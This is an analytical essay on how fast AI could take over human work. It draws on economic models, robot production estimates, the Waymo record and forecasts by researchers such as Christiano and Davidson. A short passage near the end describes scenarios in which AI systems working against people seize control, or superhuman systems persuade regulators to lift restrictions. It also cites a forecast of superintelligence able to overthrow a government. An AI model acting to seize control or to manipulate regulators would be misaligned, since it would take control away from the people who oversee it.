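An AI also needs access to a firm's records before it can do the firm's work. Clerical and administrative jobs have high exposure scores, which measure how suitable work is for AI, but their workers use AI less than those scores predict. Bick and colleagues think compliance rules, data privacy and modest technical skills may all contribute. Workers in occupations with a lot of autonomy use AI more than expected, perhaps because they don't need anyone's permission and can benefit from getting more done.

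That pattern also suggests that workers might resist by not telling managers what AI can do. An employee who finds that AI can do half of the job has little reason to tell a manager who might respond by cutting the job. Employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected the cut of 0.7%. Governments can also resist on workers' behalf. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recounts that Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make her subjects beggars.

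Firms must also reorganise. In the book *Messy Jobs* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that someone has to do together. Giving one of those tasks to a machine means passing information back and forth, which can take more work than the machine saves. Workers also have to learn to use AI. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose main tasks suit AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. The researchers' explanation is that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort. If so, the many people who started using it in the past two years should use it more heavily in the next few, even if the models stop improving.

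Finally, some customers want to deal with a person. Tawil expects the jobs of therapists, judges and food-service workers, among others, to be safe for the immediate future, in some cases for this reason.

Better AI should shrink several of these obstacles, because it will make fewer errors, need less supervision and help with its own installation. It will do much less to change licensing rules and customers' preferences, which could last for decades. How much these lengthen the transition depends on how much work they protect. If they protect 5% of all work, they hardly affect the time AI's share takes to rise from 10% to 90%, but if they protect 15%, the share cannot reach 90% until they weaken.

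### Radiology

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, show how several obstacles combine in one regulated profession. Hinton wrongly forecast that they would nearly disappear, but AI did enter the field. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Their uses include spotting possible tumours, flagging urgent scans, measuring organs, sharpening images and helping to draft reports.

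Yet the United States is short of radiologists, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. Besides finding abnormalities, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, tell other doctors about them and sign the report. Hundreds of AI products can each improve part of this work even if none can do the whole job.

Demand has grown as well, partly because the population is ageing. If radiologists spent half their time reading scans and AI halved that time, each of them could handle a third more patients. Demand growth of 3% a year would absorb the whole gain in about ten years, and hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before. The transition would be a quarter complete if measured by tasks, but it would not show up in the number of jobs.

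The backlogs make it unlikely that hospitals lack the incentive to use AI. A hospital with a month's worth of unread scans has a strong reason to let a machine read them unaided if that is safe and legal. Either the machines still can't do the whole job, or the rules and the fear of liability keep hospitals from letting them, and the number of radiologists isn't enough to tell which. If ability is the obstacle, a general AI system that can read records and talk to doctors might remove it within a few years, but if the law is the obstacle, hospitals couldn't use such a system until the law changed.

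### Competition and rules on use

People who expect fast adoption reply that competition will force reluctant firms to use AI. The best lawyers often charge over $1,000 an hour, so Tawil sees an immense incentive to use AI wherever possible. An old law firm might keep its junior staff out of habit, but a new one could start with AI and offer the same service for less. The old firm would then have to do the same or lose its clients.

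Competition can take a long time to spread AI if existing firms do not copy those that rely on it. The formula for the two-rate model applies here, with the sales of firms that rely on AI in place of AI output and the sales of all other firms in place of human output. If sales at the firms that rely on AI grow 20% a year relative to sales at the rest, their market share takes 24 years to rise from 10% to 90%. At 50% a year, it takes 11 years, and if their relative sales double every year, it takes under seven. Software companies sometimes grow that fast, but hospitals and accounting firms very rarely do. The threat of competition could spread AI much sooner, since a manager who sees one rival fail may change course at once.

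Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger and more productive firms, as the argument predicts. But productive firms may just be quicker to adopt anything new. Nine in ten executives had also seen no effect on productivity, and without a large productivity gain, adopters have no cost advantage over other firms. Competition is also weak in much of the economy. For example, nobody can open a rival court, and a company without licensed doctors cannot undercut a hospital.

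Rules that limit the use of AI don't necessarily slow its improvement. A ban on AI diagnosis, unlike an agreement to slow AI development, would not stop AI companies from training better models or using them for their own research. AI's abilities could then grow much faster than its use until the ban ended.

### What faster adoption would do to workers

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models how the speed of automation affects the people whom AI displaces. It compares two economies in which AI eventually takes over the same 35% of tasks. Going from 10% to 90% of that level takes 14.6 years in one economy and 4.4 years in the other.

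Both spans come from assumptions, not adoption data. Levy Yeyati assumes that adoption follows the same logistic curve as in the two-rate model, with a constant κ (kappa) in place of the gap between the two growth rates. Setting κ to 0.3 gives 14.6 years, and setting it to 1 gives 4.4. Levy Yeyati also assumes that AI stops at 35% of tasks, so its share rises only from 3.5% to 31.5% during either span, and people still do most of the work at the end.

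Displaced workers retrain, but teachers and training places are limited. At the peak, the slow economy displaces 2.6% of its workforce a year and the fast one 8.75%. In the main scenario, the economy can retrain and place at most 2.6% a year, so a long queue builds up in the fast economy and workers wait longer for a new job. Many of them finish retraining at around the same time, which temporarily lowers wages in the jobs they move to. More people also give up and leave the labour force.

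| | Slow economy | Fast economy |
|---|---|---|
| 10-to-90 span | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement, as a share of the workforce | 2.6% a year | 8.75% a year |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same, with half the retraining capacity | 24.4% | 45.3% |

Levy Yeyati set the model to match the 8.0%, a rate he derived from a US survey of displaced workers, and the model then produced the 26.0%. AI displaces nearly a third of the workforce in both economies after the starting date, so the difference between the two rates amounts to almost 6% of all workers. He calculates that the benefits of the faster transition outweigh its losses only if AI eventually raises productivity by at least 7.2%, counting the value of free time to people who stop working. The threshold is 12% if he leaves out free time and counts only what they would have produced.

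Levy Yeyati acknowledges that nobody has measured how many people an economy can retrain in a year, and the results depend heavily on that number. Other research suggests that retraining could be a tight constraint. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6 to 16 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, depending partly on how fast firms adopt automation. Only about one in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential such as a licence or certificate.

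The data on assisted hours can give a rough idea of which economy more closely resembles today's. If AI eventually helps with 35% of all hours, the rise from 4.1% to 6.3% corresponds to a κ of about 0.29 and a span of 15 years, almost exactly the slower case. But AI can help workers without displacing them, and the use of agents could sharply increase the pace.

In the model, workers' hardship never slows adoption. But real workers who spend years waiting for a new job can vote for governments that protect the jobs they lost. A transition that starts on the 4.4-year path could therefore slow partway, most likely where retraining places are scarcest.

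## Physical work, robots and construction

If AI could do every office job tomorrow, people would still do most of the world's work. Erdil estimates that workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year, of which about $20 trillion is for work they could do remotely. The other $30 trillion, or 60%, is for work that requires handling things or being in a particular place. According to figures from Korinek and colleagues, 38% of US workers have jobs outside management, the professions, sales and offices. That share excludes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, who also have to work in person.

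If AI did all the remote work and nothing else, its share of all work, weighted by pay, would be 40%. To reach 90%, machines would also have to do five sixths of the physical work.

### Moravec's paradox as a growth model

Tasks that people find easy, such as crossing a cluttered room and picking up a cup, have been hard for machines, while tasks that people find hard, such as algebra, have been easy for them. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and it became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, so they involve far more computation than we notice.

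Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, modifies a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In Restrepo's model, AI can do any task given enough computing power, and workers' share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Bara adds Moravec's paradox by assuming that physical tasks need much more computing power than cognitive ones.

Bara's illustration has one cognitive task and one physical task, each with half of all spending. Machines can take over a task once the computing done in a year is enough to replace all the human hours. The inputs are:

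- 10^14 FLOP to replace an hour of cognitive work;
- 10^21 FLOP to replace an hour of physical work;
- a billion hours of human work a year;
- 10^22 FLOP of computing a year at the start, growing about 22% a year (a continuous rate of 0.2).

Replacing a billion hours of cognitive work takes 10^23 FLOP, ten times the starting amount. Computing power grows that much in about 11.5 years, or (ln 10)/0.2. Replacing physical work takes 10^30 FLOP, a hundred million times the starting amount, which computing power reaches after about 92 years, or (ln 10^8)/0.2. Between those two points, workers keep half of all income.

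Neither date is a usable forecast. A billion hours is the work of only about 500,000 people, and with two billion workers both dates would be about 41 years later. Bara also puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22 FLOP per second, but the illustration uses 10^22 FLOP per year, which is about 30 million times less. With the per-second figure and no other change, there would be enough computing for the physical work in about six years.

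Neither of these numbers affects the 81-year gap between the dates, which is the logarithm of the cost ratio divided by the growth rate, (ln 10^7)/0.2. That growth rate, equivalent to 22% a year, looks far too low, since AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The next table changes only the growth rate.

| Yearly growth of computing power | Cognitive work | Physical work | Gap |
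|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (Bara) | 11.5 years | 92 years | 81 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 27 years | 23 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 20 years | 18 years |
| 3.3-fold | 1.9 years | 15 years | 13.5 years |

The last row probably makes the fast case look stronger than it is, because growth that depends on rising spending is unlikely to last fifteen years. But the illustration's compute ratio of ten million may also be too high. Bara cites estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP per second for reasoning and 10^15 to 10^18 for dexterous movement, so the ratio could be anywhere from a hundred to ten million. With a ratio of a hundred and Bara's growth rate, the gap would be 23 years.

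In this model, computing power is also the only limit on machines. Physical work requires robots too, and they have to be built.

### What robots can do so far

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots' bodies are already good enough. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build structures under water and perform surgery. Binder argues that these machines lacked a cheap mind, and that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

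That is nearly true by definition, because operating a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. But we can't infer from it when AI will learn that job, which could be among the last AI learns if Moravec was right.

The best recent evidence comes from the American company Figure, which tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had never seen. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. The test covered 420 trials, and *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that performance rose predictably as Figure added training data, much as it does for language models.

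This is evidence against the idea that movement needs an entirely different kind of progress. But a robot that fails at 44% of its chores needs someone standing by. These chores were also low-risk, such as handling towels, and the same failure rate would be more dangerous in work like lifting patients.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. If models do well on this test, robots could improve whenever the models do, without separate research for each job.

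Few humanoid robots do ordinary work yet. IDC (2026) found that over 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated that manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5% in the first half of 2026.

### The long record of driverless cars

Driverless cars show how slowly a good demonstration can turn into a dependable service. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, took about twenty years to develop its cars. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the company provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and operated in 15 American cities by October 2026.

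Waymo's fleet is still small. Bloomberg's estimates for each city, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to a little over 3,600 cars. The fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is roughly 0.006%.

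How soon that share becomes large depends on which recent growth rate continues. If Waymo's mileage tripled every year, as its rides did in 2025, it would reach 10% of American driving in about seven years and 90% two years after that. Growth in California has been much slower, with 1.53 million rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At 50% a year, Waymo's mileage would take over 18 years to reach 10% of American driving and at least another five to reach 90%.

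Part of the slowdown was temporary, because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. But its cars carried no passenger for nearly 48% of the miles they drove in California that quarter, and its remote staff helped a car about four times per hundred rides. Hong adds that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the same quarter, so expansion still depends on investors.

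The delay came from making the cars safe enough, getting permission and preparing one city after another. None of it came from a shortage of vehicles, since carmakers build tens of millions of cars a year.

Other robots may not need twenty years. A car has to be extremely reliable before it can carry its first passenger, whereas a warehouse robot can be useful even if it occasionally drops a box. However, a driver only steers, accelerates and brakes, while a care assistant or a builder does hundreds of different things with their hands, often in places nobody designed for machines.

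### How many doublings it would take

Even if robots become good enough, manufacturers will have to build enough of them to matter, and current output is tiny. Estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 range from just over 13,000 (research firm Omdia, quoted in Fortune, 2026) to about 16,000 (Denain and Rivière, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, 2026). Shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), which implies about 50,000 for the whole year.

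Even the number of humanoid robots shipped is disputed. According to a Chinese industry report, China alone shipped more than 40,000 in six months (described in Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

This worked example starts at 50,000 robots a year and assumes that two billion people do physical work (Denain and Rivière say only that the number is in the billions). It also assumes that each robot replaces one person and lasts ten years. The goal is to have a billion robots in use, enough to do half the work.

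If output doubles every year, most robots in use are less than two years old, so output must reach about 690 million a year before a billion are at work. That takes nearly 14 doublings. With slower growth, more older robots are still running when the total reaches a billion, so 12 or 13 doublings are enough.

| Doubling time | Yearly output when a billion are in use | Time to reach a billion | Time from 10% to 90% of physical work |
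|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 690 million | 14 years | 3 years |
| 2 years | 360 million | 26 years | 6 years |
| 4 years | 210 million | 48 years | 13 years |

The times in the last column are short because going from 200 million robots to 1.8 billion takes only a little over three doublings, though in practice growth would slow near the end as the best uses filled up. Most of the wait comes before robots do a tenth of physical work. The transition in physical work alone would therefore start late and go fairly quickly. But the transition in all work starts when AI takes over a tenth of the total, which office work could achieve by itself. It would then include most of the years spent building up from 50,000 robots, which can make it last decades instead of years.

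The starting figure matters less than the doubling time. Using the Chinese count would save less than one doubling. If robots worked around the clock, each could put in the hours of about four people, which would save two doublings. Those two doublings would take two years with yearly doubling and eight years with four-year doubling.

Recent growth has been faster than any row in the table. Counterpoint Research counted nearly four times as many shipments in the first half of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. At that pace, robots would reach a billion in about seven years. Denain and Rivière call the trend "probably anomalous", because the numbers are so small and most buyers want a humanoid for research or publicity. They are more confident in the trend for four-legged robots, which customers already use for inspection and security. Output of those robots doubles every ten months,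 while output of robotic arms, an established product, takes about eight years to double.

Forecasters expect something in between. IDC predicts 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which would mean doubling about every 14 months from now on.

### How fast factories could respond

Factories have changed quickly in wartime. American output of fighter planes grew 25% a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, doubling every eight months. Car plants switched to making military vehicles. Synthetic rubber output grew 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing, though Denain and Rivière note that building the industry took four years even with huge government funding.

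In one scenario, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's largest plants, and the car industry already has many times that much.

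Parts are a tighter limit, and the scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If all the suitable reducers made today went into humanoids, they would supply about 500,000 a year. Making reducers requires accuracy to within micrometres but no clean rooms, so Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold under strong demand. They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

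Growing from today's 50,000 robots to ten million by then would take between seven and eight doublings in four years. Reaching a billion working robots would take six more. The estimate assumes that ordinary people run the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots, so later doublings could come faster.

Until there are enough robots, AI could direct people instead. It might tell a former office worker through an earpiece which wire to connect, then check the result through a camera. Binder expects that factories might employ more people during the boom. Denain and Rivière estimate that the robot industry itself could make ten million humanoids a year with only 40,000 to 120,000 workers, most of them without advanced skills.

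Having AI direct human workers would raise output early, but people would still be doing the physical tasks. This would shorten the transition only if people used the extra output to build robots sooner.

### How fast an automated industry could double

Binder goes further and asks how fast industry could grow if machines did all the work, including making more machines. The calculation uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the buildings and equipment each one uses. Binder uses these to work out the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made.

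If robots did the work, physical output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumers. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

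Binder's calculation is cautious in assuming no new technology. But it also assumes AI that can do any human job, which Binder says today's systems are not close to. Binder expects growth to start below the full rate, with the economy's total output taking several years to double the first time, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce.

Building times slow this kind of growth, since a factory adds nothing until somebody has finished it. A rough formula shows by how much. Let r be the new capacity that each unit of working capacity can produce in a year, L the building time in years and g the resulting growth rate. Then

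g × e^(gL) = r

The table sets r at 0.69, so that capacity would double every year if building were instant.

| Building time | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 9 months | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 years | 4.6 years |

Binder's fuller calculation includes construction delays and still gives a doubling time well under two years. Delays alone would raise the doubling time to four years only if the average project took most of a decade.

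A new mine often needs more than ten years from discovery to production. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow the rest. But that argument doesn't account for delays, since a copper mine that opens in 2038 can't supply copper in 2032 at any price. Existing mines could produce more and manufacturers could switch materials, so I would be surprised if these delays stopped the first few doublings, but they could easily slow the later ones.

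Power stations are also slow to build. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. That would probably be enough for the robots. A billion of them drawing an average of half a kilowatt each would use 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the electricity the world uses now. Giving each robot the computing power of one H100 chip would add 1,400 gigawatts. Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run short. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

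Much of the delay comes from law and habit, which is why the same kind of factory takes six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Binder expects construction to move to wherever governments allow it. A country that kept its current permit rules might then import robots instead of building them, and robots could still take over its physical work quickly unless it also restricted their use.

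## What months, years and decades would each require, and what forecasters expect

The length of the transition depends on how much earlier AI takes over some tasks than others. Before AI takes over any task, developers have to make it capable enough, firms have to start using it and, for physical work, somebody has to build the robots. Adding up the time these steps take gives only the date at which AI takes over that task, so a long total doesn't mean the transition must last decades.

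### How delays combine

A delay that is the same for every task makes the transition later but not longer, as the two-rate model showed. Expecting laws and habits to hold AI back for 20 years is therefore a reason to expect a late transition, but not a long one unless the delay differs between tasks.

The 10-to-90 span grows only if the delay differs between tasks. Suppose the dates at which AI becomes able to do each task follow a bell-shaped curve with a 10-to-90 span of 4 years, and the adoption lags follow another with a span of 15 years. On a bell-shaped curve, this span is always 2.56 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If a task's lag has nothing to do with how early the ability arrived, the squares of the standard deviations add up, and so do the squares of the spans:

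combined span = √(4² + 15²) = √241 ≈ 15.5 years

The gradual arrival of ability adds only about six months to the 15 years. More generally, if a and b are the two spans and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the delays, from −1 to 1, then

combined span = √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

| Spans of the separate delays | Combined span if the delays are unrelated | Combined span if they are perfectly correlated |
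|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 years | 5.7 years | 8 years |
| 4 and 15 years | 15.5 years | 19 years |
| 4 years, plus four delays of 5 years each | 10.8 years | 24 years |
| Three delays of 10 years each | 17.3 years | 30 years |
| 4 and 30 years | 30.3 years | 34 years |

Unrelated delays partly cancel, because a task that is late in one respect is often early in another. It would take 36 unrelated delays, each with a span of five years, to produce a combined span of 30 years. This calculation is only approximate because real delays have a skewed distribution: they cannot be negative, and a few are extremely long.

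Delays may well be related, though. Nursing is hard for AI, requires robots and a licence, and involves mistakes that can kill, so it could be late in every respect, while copy-editing could be early. But by the time later abilities arrive, firms will be used to adopting AI and AI will be better at installing itself, so the lags may be shorter. If the correlation between arrival dates and lags were −0.5, spans of 4 and 15 years would combine to only 13.5 years.

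### Where decades could come from

If the 10-to-90 span is 30 years, AI takes over the last tenth of all work at least 30 years after the first tenth. Anyone who expects a transition that long should be able to say which work is in the last tenth and why AI would take it over so much later.

A model in which the transition takes decades is hard to construct. The usual objections to a fast transition, such as slow regulators, cautious managers and the time needed for training, describe average delays, which postpone the transition without lengthening it. Slower growth in AI output would lengthen it, but in the two-rate model that growth would have to be as low as 19% a year for the transition to take 30 years. Otherwise, the model needs either one delay that differs between tasks by decades, or several smaller delays that mostly fall on the same tasks.

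AI is most likely to take over physical work late, because the robots to do it hardly exist yet. AI could reach 10% of all work by doing a quarter of the work people can do remotely, but to reach 90% it would need to do all of that remote work and five sixths of the physical work. Suppose AI reaches 10% three years from now, and robot production grows from 50,000 a year, as in the worked example above. Going from 10% to 90% would then take about 12 years if robot production doubles every year, 25 years if it doubles every two years, and nearly 50 if it doubles every four. IDC predicts a doubling about every 14 months, at which pace it would take about 13 years.

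It is therefore not hard for a model that includes physical work to produce a transition lasting decades. The models that produce a transition lasting years mostly cover cognitive tasks, and among those it is much harder to find a tenth that would be automated late.

### Complete models and long extrapolations

Some models, such as Epoch AI's GATE, calculate spending, computing power, research and automation together instead of taking one growth rate as given. Like Davidson's model, GATE depends on the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. With its median settings, it projects AI that can do almost everything in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Unless AI had already passed the 20% mark by the end of 2025, going from 20% to 100% takes less than nine years in this model.

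Davidson's model gave 2040 when he built it, and newer data on computing power and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. To make the transition in ability last more than ten years, he had to assume that full automation would take at least 10^38 FLOP, a hundred times his median guess. AI progress was already fast, and he expected it to speed up once AI could do a fifth of the work. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortens the transition by a factor of about 2.5. Because GATE and Davidson's model share a method, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

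The AI Futures Model gives longer durations more often. With Eli Lifland's settings from December 2025, it gave a 43% chance that AI would go from doing all the coding at a leading company to superintelligence in under three years. In the median case, if better research taste is the only source of improvement, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 13 years, compared with five years at a steady pace. The model also includes growth in the number of chips, which would shorten this time.

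Extrapolating from past automation gives far longer times. Robin Hanson asked researchers who had worked in AI for about 20 years how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in that time. A typical answer was 5–10% of the way. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and the middle 80% would take 160 to 320. The weak-link models based on American business since 1950 also extrapolate from the past, starting from the slow pace at which earlier machines took over tasks.

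Erdil shows that estimates of when remote work will be fully automated depend heavily on which trend is extrapolated. Extrapolating the labour share of the US economy gives a century or more. Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue gives seven or eight years if it keeps growing by the same percentage. But from early 2023 to early 2025, Nvidia's annualised revenue grew by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take about 250 years to reach the $20 trillion that people earn from remote work. Erdil expects a slower transition than most AI researchers do, but still considers this linear extrapolation clearly too pessimistic.

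Hanson's figure assumes that researchers can judge what fraction of the distance they have covered and that the pace stays the same. The second assumption failed in mathematics, where AI went from schoolchild level to research level in five years. The extrapolation may still be a fair guide to work in which AI has improved as slowly as it did before 2012, if any such work makes up a tenth of the economy.

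### What a transition of months would require

In 2021, Christiano told Filan that Yudkowsky would probably see a good chance that only one month would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. In the fast scenario, AI first becomes good at improving AI. It goes through many generations inside one laboratory while hardly affecting anything outside, and vastly more capable systems enter the world only at the end.

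Christiano's objection was quantitative. Suppose human researchers double AI's productivity every year. When AI can do as much research as they do, this is like adding a second team of the same size, so the next doubling takes six months rather than a week.

To continue the example, suppose AI's research output doubles each time and ideas never become harder to find. The next doublings take 4 months, 2.4 months, 1.3 months and so on. The first five take about 14 months in total, and all the later ones, however many there are, take less than one month combined.

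The disagreement is partly about when AI would affect the economy. If people start using each generation of AI as it appears, productivity rises more than a year before the end of the shift. If a developer keeps its AI for its own research, human productivity might double only in the final month. Christiano thought the second case unlikely, because systems that matched people at AI research would also match them at many other jobs, and AI would by then be one of the world's most important industries. The growth of AI companies' revenue since then suggests he was right about AI's commercial importance.

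A transition within months would require nearly every obstacle to be removed at once. If separate delays vary independently, their combined span is at least as long as the longest individual span, so a single delay that varied by two years would rule out a transition of months. Davidson describes two ways it could still happen. Companies might concentrate on improving their AI instead of selling it, then suddenly release superhuman systems that could persuade regulators to lift restrictions. Or AI systems working against people might seize control, after which people's decisions about adoption would no longer matter.

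Neither event would produce a billion robots within a year. Even if robot output doubled every year, machines would need about three years to go from doing 10% of physical work to doing 90%. A transition within months is therefore possible in what AI can do at a computer, and perhaps in who holds power, but very unlikely in physical work such as bricklaying.

### What the models leave out

People who expect decades can reply that models omit whatever nobody can measure, such as office politics, distrust, lawsuits and the unwritten knowledge of how a workplace runs. Someone with long experience of organisations may understand these frictions well without being able to quantify them.

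In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan wondered whether people who deploy AI without much success might know something about its limits that the industry does not. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes and can tell when it has failed.

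The usual benchmarks give the same 70% score to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and to one that might fail at any task three times in ten. The first agent can take over the tasks it succeeds at, but a person has to check everything the second one does. Users ran into this problem before anyone measured it, so their doubts were informative.

How much weight to give the common feeling that the transition will be slow depends on how common that feeling would be if a fast transition were coming. Suppose somebody who has studied the models gives decades a 20% chance, and that 90% of people would expect decades if the transition were really going to take that long. If 70% would expect decades even if it were going to take years, the fact that most people expect decades raises the chance only to 24%. If just 30% would, it raises the chance to 43%. The smaller adjustment is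 more reasonable, because nobody has lived through a fast transition and the feeling would probably be common either way.

The record of recent forecasts gives little reason to expect slow progress in AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

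Forecasts of AI's abilities are less informative about frictions, which mostly affect its use. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions held up well, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones failed. Forecasters have therefore been weakest on the subjects that will determine how quickly people adopt AI, which is a good reason for wide error bars in both directions on the speed of adoption.

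Lifland has tried to correct his models for what they omit, with mixed results. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, its model predicted a superhuman AI programmer in December 2028, and he chose 2030 to allow for unknown errors. At the end of 2025, he thought the later date looked better. But by November 2026, he and his colleagues expected AI that could replace the best researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027, which would mean he had moved the earlier forecast in the wrong direction.

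He adjusted the duration in the opposite direction, shortening it. The model had given a 43% chance of less than three years between automated coding and superintelligence, and he raised it to 60%. He did so mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, its effect on the rest of the economy, and a possible shift to research that needs less computing, all of which would speed things up.

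*AI 2027* described a fast scenario in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence within the year 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measures they had predicted for 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, that year of progress would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. For the transition to take decades, the error would have to be at least ten times as large.

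### The forecasts side by side

Christiano's forecasts show that how long the shift takes is a separate question from when it arrives. His estimates of its duration have hardly changed. He gave perhaps two years in 2018, about three in 2021 and a couple of years in 2023, though with different start and end points. In 2023 he told Patel that he expected the last stretch, from AI that can do literally all human cognitive work to AI that could build a Dyson sphere, to take only weeks or months. A Dyson sphere would capture around a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

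His estimates of when AI will arrive have changed far more. In 2023, he gave AI of that kind a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, but stressed that his error bars were wide because nobody had a trend connecting a model's size to the work it could do. In November 2026, as Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed development.

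Others have also shortened their forecasts. Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In April 2025, Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance within ten. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He also put the chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

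Many of these revisions followed METR's report on Anthropic (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026), so they are not independent of one another. For the AI Futures Project's update, Lifland and colleagues used their main model and several simple extrapolations to estimate when AI could replace the best researchers, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods start from data about the same company, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

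| Forecaster and date | Start | End | Forecast | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | very significant economic impact | AI does literally everything | perhaps 2 years | duration |
| Christiano, 2021 | AI doubles human productivity | human labour is obsolete | about 3 years (1 to 5) | duration |
| Yudkowsky, as described by Christiano in 2021 | AI doubles human productivity | human labour is obsolete | good chance of 1 month | duration |
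| Christiano, 2023 | AI does human jobs | AI could build a Dyson sphere | a couple of years | duration |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% | even odds of under 3 years | duration |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI in use for 20% of economic tasks | over 95% | about 10 years | duration |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AI does all the coding at a leading company | superintelligence | 60% chance of under 3 years | duration |
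| Narayanan, July 2026 | work not yet reorganised around AI | work fundamentally reorganised | a couple of decades | duration |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | none | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | arrival |
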